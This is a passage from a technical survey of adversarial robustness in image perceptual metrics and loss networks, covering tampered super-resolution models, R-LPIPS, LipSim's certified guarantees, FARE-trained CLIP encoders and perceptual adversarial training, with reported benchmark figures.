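AdvSR's training penalises differences in VGG features between the output and the original, but a low penalty does not oblige another network to give both images the same label. It helps to ask when it would. Suppose that a classifier computes its scores from the same features $\phi$ as the perceptual loss, and that its highest score leads the second highest by $m$. If moving the features by a distance $d$ can reduce this lead by at most $Ld$, the label cannot change as long as

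$$L\,\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|<m .$$

So even a classifier built on VGG is guaranteed to keep its label only if the feature distance is small compared with the top class's lead over the next. A classifier with different features has no such guarantee, because its features may change a lot in directions where VGG's hardly change. Kettunen and colleagues' attacks on LPIPS showed that pixels, at least, can change a lot in such directions.

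The AdvSR results are consistent with this reasoning but don't test it directly. Even a clean SwinIR's output has an LPIPS distance of 0.12 from the original, so the tampered output is not especially close to the original. Two enlargements can be equally far from the original but differ from it in different ways, and the paper doesn't report the distance between the clean and tampered outputs. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues also didn't train a version without the VGG term, which would have shown whether that term makes the attack harder.

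Rajabi and colleagues made the missing comparison for a different attack, which uses a single perturbation for all images. They measured the perceptual distance between the clean and perturbed versions of each image. It averaged only 0.0005 for the small images and 0.06 for the enlarged ones, yet the ResNet-101 misclassified 92.4 per cent of the enlargements. A low perceptual distance is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will give two pictures the same label, though it is reasonable evidence that they look alike.

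### Checking a downloaded network

Research on backdoors suggests two possible defences. *BadSR* (2025), which presents a backdoor attack on super-resolution, cites Neural Cleanse, a method that searches a classifier for hidden triggers, and a paper claiming that fine-tuning is enough to remove a backdoor. Searching for triggers may not detect AdvSR, because it has none. Fine-tuning on clean data might work, and Duba-Sullivan and colleagues list it as a defence still to be tested.

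Two of them later proposed a method for detecting AdvSR. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen, 2026) measures how strongly an enlarged image contains patterns at each of 256 levels, from coarse to fine. A small program trained on these measurements then classifies the network that produced the image as clean or tampered. The method works without access to the later classifier.

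When the program had seen examples from the same type of network, it was right for 84.5 per cent of images from SRCNN, 97.0 per cent from EDSR and 96.2 per cent from SwinIR. A user can run many images through one network and combine the results, so even 84.5 per cent accuracy could be enough for a fairly reliable verdict if the errors on different images are mostly independent.

The check is less dependable for unfamiliar designs. When Reid and colleagues left one type of network out of the training data, accuracy on the omitted type was 96.6 per cent for EDSR and 86.4 per cent for SwinIR, but the program labelled every image from a tampered SRCNN as clean. More images from the other two would not help, because tampering adds very fine patterns to their output but mostly reduces them in SRCNN's, and a program trained to detect an excess misses the reduction. Training on all three designs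 raised accuracy on SRCNN to 85.6 per cent.

Reid and colleagues didn't test the check against an attacker who tries to avoid it, even though the AdvSR paper had already named control of the output's frequencies as a way to make the attack harder to notice. They also write that they have since refined the attack to work with more classes and be less visible. They show examples but give no success rates, so it is unclear how far the poor results with 20 classes still apply.

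Testing the whole system on labelled images would be a more direct check than any measure of image quality, if the user checks accuracy for each class separately. With five classes, the tampered SwinIR lowers overall accuracy from 97.6 to 82.4 per cent, which a user would easily notice. With 1,000 equally common classes, the same failure in one class would lower overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

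## Training feature extractors and metrics to resist attack

E-LPIPS makes LPIPS harder to attack but leaves the classifier inside it unchanged. Other defenses change the weights, with methods ranging from recalibrating LPIPS on perturbed images to fine-tuning an entire encoder. One defense builds the network so that a perturbation of a given size can change its output by no more than a known amount.

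### R-LPIPS

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, applied adversarial training to the calibration of LPIPS. Each training question has a reference $x$, two distorted versions $x_0$ and $x_1$, and the share $h$ of people who preferred one of them. R-LPIPS perturbs $x_0$ before each adjustment of the channel weights $w$ to make the prediction of $h$ as bad as possible:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell_{ce}\left[g_\theta\big(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\,d_w(x,x_1)\big),\,h\right].$$

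$g_\theta$ is the small network that turns the two distances into a prediction, and $\ell_{ce}$ is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong predictions. Because AlexNet's filters stay fixed, training can reduce the weight of channels that perturbations easily change, but it cannot create less sensitive channels.

R-LPIPS was only slightly more robust than LPIPS. On BAPPS, the forced-choice dataset of Zhang and colleagues, LPIPS scored an average of 69.8 per cent over six kinds of distortion, and R-LPIPS scored 69.2 per cent. When PGD perturbed $x_0$ with a budget of 8/255, the LPIPS score fell to 59.9 per cent and the R-LPIPS score to 62.4 per cent.

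Both attacked scores look too high. Ghildyal and Liu did far more damage to LPIPS with half that budget. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, later tested R-LPIPS with 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size. They perturbed the reference, which affects both distances. With a budget of 4/255, R-LPIPS's accuracy on the BAPPS questions was only 7.0 per cent.

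Ghazanfari and colleagues also measured how far an attack can inflate the distance between a photograph and its perturbed copy. With a budget of 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels, the LPIPS distance for nearly every image exceeded 0.5, which they take as the point at which people notice a difference. The R-LPIPS distance stayed far below 0.5, even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS itself.

However, the threshold of 0.5 was meant for LPIPS. If the new training had only halved every channel weight, all distances would be a quarter as large, including those between unrelated photographs. Dividing by the average distance between different photographs, as Kettunen and colleagues did, would show how much of the improvement is real.

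### How LipSim certifies an answer

All of these results depend on the attack, and a stronger one can always lower them. The same five researchers therefore built a metric with a mathematical guarantee. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, use a feature extractor $f$ with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which means that it never magnifies a change:

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2 .$$

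The budget here is the total length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes.

A chain of functions that never magnify a change cannot magnify one either, so it is enough to build each layer this way. LipSim uses a published layer design that divides by a factor computed from the layer's own weights. With one input $x$, one weight $w$ and an offset $b$, the layer reduces to

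$$x-\frac{2}{w}\max(0,\,wx+b).$$

The function's slope is 1 where $wx+b$ is negative and −1 where $wx+b$ is positive, so the output never changes by more than the input does, whatever the trained value of $w$.

The guarantee also needs embeddings of length 1. Dividing each embedding by its length would break the Lipschitz bound because it magnifies short vectors, as it does in LPIPS. LipSim instead adds a constant to make the embeddings long enough, then shortens only those longer than 1. If an embedding is still too short, the metric returns no result, but this never happened in the main tests.

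The distance between two images is $d(x,y)=1-\langle f(x),f(y)\rangle$, where the brackets denote the dot product. Suppose that LipSim ranks image $a$ closer to the reference $x$ than image $b$. Its margin is

$$M=d(x,b)-d(x,a)=\langle f(x),\,f(a)-f(b)\rangle .$$

Perturbing $x$ moves $f(x)$ by at most $\|\delta\|_2$, so it can reduce the margin by at most $\|\delta\|_2\,\|f(a)-f(b)\|_2$. The ranking therefore cannot change as long as the perturbation is shorter than

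$$R=\frac{M}{\|f(a)-f(b)\|_2}.$$

For example, let the two distances be 0.30 and 0.18, and let the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ be 0.4 apart. The margin is 0.12 and the certified radius is 0.3. A simpler method, which bounds the change in each distance by $\|\delta\|_2$ and so the change in the margin by twice that, would certify a radius of only 0.06. Computing $R$ takes one pass through the network for each image, whereas randomised smoothing, an older approach, has to evaluate many noisy copies.

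### What the certificate is worth

Ghazanfari and colleagues trained LipSim to imitate DreamSim, a metric that joins the embeddings of three encoders (DINO and two versions of CLIP). They then fine-tuned it on NIGHTS, a forced-choice dataset of synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, colour or the number of objects, whereas BAPPS mostly covers noise, blur and processing errors. Fine-tuning rewarded wide margins because a wider margin gives a larger certified radius.

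The LipSim version trained for the widest margins was correct on 82.9 per cent of the clean NIGHTS questions, against 96.2 per cent for DreamSim. It was provably correct on 66.4 per cent at a radius of 36/255, 44.9 per cent at 72/255 and 23.5 per cent at 108/255. On BAPPS, which was not used in its training, its certified score at the largest radius was 6.8 per cent.

These radii are very small. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of length 108/255 can change one colour value by 108 brightness levels, or every value by about 0.28 of a level, which is about the size of the error from rounding colours to whole levels. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 is 29 times as long.

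The certificate is also conservative. A version of LipSim with narrower margins was provably correct on 11.2 per cent of NIGHTS questions at a perturbation length of 108/255, or 0.42. Under APGD attacks of length 0.5 and 3, it still scored 82.9 and 61.8 per cent, while DreamSim scored 46.3 and 0.9 per cent. An attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy and a certificate gives a lower bound, so the true figure lies somewhere in the wide gap between them.

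Measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. When attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.03, LipSim scored 75.3 per cent under PGD but only 15.2 per cent under APGD. Testing with PGD alone would have made it seem highly robust.

The Lipschitz bound limits only one of Kettunen and colleagues' two attacks on LPIPS. It prevents a small perturbation from producing a large distance. Because the embeddings have length 1, the distance between an image and its perturbed copy is at most $\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2$. The bound does not stop two very different pictures from having almost the same embedding, which is the more dangerous weakness for a training loss. Even a useless network that gave every picture the same embedding would satisfy the bound.

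### Fine-tuning a whole encoder

Croce and colleagues started with large encoders that were already good judges of similarity and made them robust. Their main method, an existing one called FARE, makes a copy $\phi$ of the original encoder $\phi_{orig}$ and trains it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{FARE}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|\phi_{orig}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2 .$$

For each photograph, an attack searches for the perturbation that moves the copy's embedding furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean photograph. Training then moves the copy's embedding back toward the original one. The method needs no labels, and because the target is the original embedding, other programs built on CLIP can use the new encoder in place of the old one. TeCoA, an alternative for CLIP, uses labels and trains the encoder to match each perturbed photograph with the text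 that names its class. Both methods used ImageNet and a perturbation budget of 4/255.

The table compares the results with the earlier metrics. All figures come from Croce and colleagues, who perturbed the reference image with APGD.

| Metric | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, 4/255 per pixel | NIGHTS, total length 3 | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, 4/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
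| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, widest margins | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32, with FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% | 70.6% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32, with TeCoA | 91.0% | 79.1% | 79.7% | 74.1% | 29.2% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16, with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |

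(ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are transformers that divide the image into patches of 32 and 16 pixels.)

On NIGHTS, the fine-tuned CLIP encoders are far more robust than R-LPIPS or LipSim, although they were never trained on human judgements. The comparison does not isolate the training method, because the systems also differ in data and architecture. CLIP was pretrained on about two billion captioned images. LipSim was trained on ImageNet with a restricted architecture, and R-LPIPS is limited to AlexNet's filters. The test that allows changes of up to 4/255 per pixel also matches the attack that FARE and TeCoA were trained against. Under the other kind of budget, the gap to LipSim is smaller, and LipSim is the only one of these metrics with a proof of robustness.

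Croce and colleagues checked that their attack was not failing for technical reasons. Running it for more steps hardly lowered the scores, a large enough budget lowered them to zero, and an attack that uses no gradients did no better.

On BAPPS, however, the robust encoders still got at least seven out of ten questions wrong under attack. This is probably because many BAPPS candidates are close to each other, as in the compression contest that Ghildyal and Liu tested, so a small shift in the embedding can reverse their order. The NIGHTS figures are therefore too optimistic for comparing super-resolution programs.

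Croce and colleagues also tested the encoders as filters for pornographic images. The filter finds the most similar picture in a labelled collection and copies its label. The attacker knew the encoder but not the collection, and tried to make explicit images pass as safe with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack reduced the share of explicit images that the filter detected from 91.6 to 4.2 per cent with an ordinary CLIP, and from 92.2 to 75.0 per cent with the FARE version. LipSim detected only 65.8 per cent without an attack.

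### Why the clean scores rose

Adversarial training normally lowers accuracy on clean images, and it did so when Croce and colleagues used the encoders to classify pictures. But FARE raised CLIP ViT-B/32's score on clean NIGHTS images from 85.1 to 91.1 per cent, and every other encoder they tested also improved on both datasets.

They suggest that robust training suppresses non-robust features and so gives more weight to features with a visible meaning. Ilyas and colleagues' account explains why this should hurt classification but help perceptual distances. Non-robust features help to predict labels, but they are mostly noise in a perceptual distance because people can't see them or use them to judge similarity.

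FARE trains the new encoder to reproduce the old embeddings, so an encoder that did this perfectly would get the old scores on clean images. The improvement must therefore come from what the new encoder fails to reproduce. It probably learns to leave out the parts of an embedding that depend on faint patterns, because those parts are hard to recover once an attacker has altered the patterns.

Extra training on ImageNet is unlikely to explain FARE's gain. Without perturbations, the FARE loss would be zero from the start because the copy already matches the original, so training would change nothing. TeCoA also learns from the labels, so its gain could come from both the extra training and the perturbations.

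Fine-tuning on human judgements removes most of the difference between ordinary and FARE encoders on clean NIGHTS images. After Croce and colleagues fine-tuned both versions of CLIP ViT-B/32 on NIGHTS, the ordinary one scored 94.8 per cent and the FARE one 95.3. This suggests that an ordinary encoder learns from human judgements to ignore much of what robust training had already removed from the FARE one. However, the ordinary version did not become robust, scoring 0.5 per cent under attack at 4/255. The FARE version scored 80.8 per cent under the same attack, even though the fine-tuning used only clean images.

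### LPIPS as a perturbation budget

A perceptual distance can also help to harden a classifier. Classifiers trained to resist one kind of attack often fail against another. On ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 classes, a ResNet-50 trained against perturbations with a per-pixel limit was 55.7 per cent accurate under that attack, but only 4.6 per cent accurate when the attacker slightly warped the image. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, therefore replaced the pixel budget with an LPIPS budget, to cover every change that people cannot see:

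$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{d(\tilde x,x)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{ce}(f_\theta(\tilde x),y)\right].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $y$ is the correct label, and $d$ is a version of LPIPS without calibrated weights. This method is called perceptual adversarial training (PAT).

Staying within an LPIPS budget is harder than staying within a pixel budget, where the attacker only has to clip each value. Their strongest attack turns the limit into a penalty, as Glaze does, and maximises

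$$\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(\tilde x,x)-\varepsilon\big).$$

If the result still exceeds the budget, the attacker multiplies $\lambda$ by ten and tries again. Training uses a faster version without this search.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the classifiers with five attacks that PAT had not used in training: two that limit pixel changes in different ways, warping, recolouring, and changes to the image's JPEG coefficients. On ImageNet-100, the classifier trained with PAT classified 32.5 per cent of images correctly under all five attacks, compared with 12.3 per cent for the best classifier trained on one of them. However, PAT reduced accuracy on clean images from 89.1 to 72.6 per cent.

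They also checked LPIPS against human vision. People saw an original and an attacked image for one second each and said whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers across seven attacks at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated strongly with the share of people who noticed it ($r=0.94$). Because this correlation uses averages for whole attacks, it could hide individual images on which LPIPS is badly wrong.

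### The circularity

PAT trains a classifier to resist perturbations within an LPIPS budget, but LPIPS is computed with a network that attackers can fool. If LPIPS underrates a visible change, the budget admits images that no longer look like the original, and the classifier is trained to give them the original label. If LPIPS exaggerates an invisible change, the budget excludes it, and the classifier never trains on a perturbation it should resist.

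The human study is somewhat reassuring about visible changes. Two of its seven attacks searched for classifier errors within an LPIPS budget, so they could have exploited directions in which LPIPS barely responds. At a given level of visibility, they fooled classifiers more often than the other attacks, but their images did not look much more different than LPIPS indicated. Kettunen and colleagues found much larger failures of LPIPS, but only by deliberately moving the image towards another photograph.

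Perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which trains classifiers on attacks within an LPIPS limit, may exclude some changes that people cannot see. In the R-LPIPS experiment, perturbations of up to 0.05 per pixel pushed almost every image beyond an LPIPS distance of 0.5, the same limit that Laidlaw and colleagues used to attack CIFAR-10 classifiers. PAT with AlexNet as the loss network was 28.7 per cent accurate against pixel perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.0 per cent for a classifier trained on that attack. Blind spots in LPIPS could explain this gap, but so could the difficulty of resisting many kinds of attack at once.

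Ghazanfari and colleagues tested PAT more directly by repeating its attacks with perturbations limited by R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS. For the AlexNet version, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack fell from 9.8 to 0.2 per cent. They conclude that their attacks are stronger, and their examples do look unchanged. But they kept the limit at 0.5, and R-LPIPS generally gives smaller values than LPIPS, so the same limit may allow larger changes. Without a human study to match the two limits, the result doesn't show that PAT missed equally visible perturbations.

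Laidlaw and colleagues also tried computing the LPIPS distance from the classifier being trained instead of from a fixed AlexNet, so the measure should become more robust along with the classifier. On ImageNet-100, the resulting classifier labelled 32.5 per cent of images correctly under all five attacks, compared with 25.5 per cent for the one trained with AlexNet distances. On CIFAR-10, with four attacks, it did worse, at 21.9 per cent against 27.8. These mixed results do not clearly show that the weakness of the fixed AlexNet was the main obstacle.

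### Robust features as a training loss

LatentLPIPS and ordinary ResNet features can rank finished pictures well but work poorly as optimisation objectives. Some evidence suggests that robust features work well for both. Croce and colleagues started with a grey image and adjusted its pixels until its embedding matched that of a photograph. This produced noise with ordinary CLIP but a recognisable picture of the same subject with the FARE version.

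In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used adversarially trained ResNet-50s to generate pictures, fill in missing regions and enlarge small images. For each task, they used the network's gradients to change the pixels and raise the score of a chosen class, as in a targeted attack. On an ordinary classifier this produces imperceptible noise, but on a robust one the changes have to form visible parts of the object.

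For super-resolution, they enlarged a small image $x_L$ by repeating pixels and then searched near the result, written $\uparrow(x_L)$, for an image that the classifier assigned more confidently to the correct class $y$:

$$\hat x_H=\arg\min_{\|x'-\uparrow(x_L)\|<\varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}(x',y).$$

At 8× enlargement, this gave a PSNR of 21.53 decibels, against 21.30 for bicubic interpolation. The gain was tiny, but the pictures were noticeably sharper, especially in the parts that identify the object. No part of the system had trained on super-resolution.

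On ImageNet, the method's generated pictures had an Inception Score of 259, better than the 233 of BigGAN, then a leading generator. But their FID, where lower is better, was 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. The Inception Score is higher when the Inception classifier labels images confidently. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between classifiers and so get confident labels. The robust network's images therefore received an inflated score on a metric that is not itself robust.

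Adversarial training makes a network rely on visible features, but these can still be irrelevant to the object. For example, one robust classifier trained to tell horses from zebras associated horses with blue sky, and an attempt to use it to turn a zebra into a horse failed.

These experiments maximise class scores rather than measure a distance between features. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues come closer to testing a perceptual loss. They trained their decoders to rebuild photographs from a classifier's features, using different combinations of losses. One of these, the feature loss, compares the features of the rebuilt and original images in the same classifier that supplied the decoder's input. The table shows results for AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, with the ordinary classifier first and the adversarially trained one second.

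| Losses used to train the decoder | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 17.56 → 19.90 dB | 0.454 → 0.505 | 0.624 → 0.596 |
| Pixel and feature | 14.46 → 17.18 dB | 0.103 → 0.284 | 0.713 → 0.601 |
| Pixel, feature and GAN | 15.06 → 17.23 dB | 0.307 → 0.358 | 0.547 → 0.567 |

The robust classifier improved PSNR by 2.3 decibels with the pixel loss alone and by 2.7 decibels with the feature loss added, so most of the improvement does not come from the feature loss. The robust classifier's features must be easier to turn back into an image.

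The robust loss looks better on the other two metrics, LPIPS and SSIM. Adding the ordinary feature loss worsened the LPIPS distance from 0.624 to 0.713 and cut SSIM by more than three quarters. Adding the robust one left LPIPS almost unchanged and cut SSIM by less than half. A robust feature loss may therefore do less damage, but the decoders also received different features, which could have affected how they responded to the loss.

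The pattern was similar in denoising. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues added strong random noise to photographs and trained decoders with pixel and feature losses to restore them. Switching from ordinary to robust AlexNet features raised PSNR by 2.2 to 2.6 decibels on three collections (from 22.63 to 25.26 on the largest). The robust version slightly outperformed an older learned denoiser on the largest collection but was 0.7 to 0.8 decibels worse on the other two. Here too, the features and the loss changed together.

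Increasing robustness can worsen some measures of image quality. When AlexNet was trained against progressively larger perturbations, the PSNR of the rebuilt images kept rising, but SSIM and LPIPS were best at a moderate perturbation size and then worsened. A feature extractor that learns to ignore faint changes may also ignore fine texture, which a super-resolution loss needs to preserve.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training a restoration or generation network with a robust loss network. Nakano's style-transfer test and Croce and colleagues' reconstructions change only the loss network's weights, but both optimise the pixels of a single image. A transformation network may gain less from a better loss than direct pixel optimisation does, as Kettunen and colleagues found with E-LPIPS.

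A direct test would train the same super-resolution network twice on the same data, once with an ordinary VGG-16 as the loss network and once with an adversarially trained one. The relative weight of the pixel and feature losses would need separate tuning for each run, because the two versions of VGG-16 can produce responses of very different sizes. Human ratings would be a safer measure of the results than LPIPS, which could favour the network trained on ordinary VGG features.
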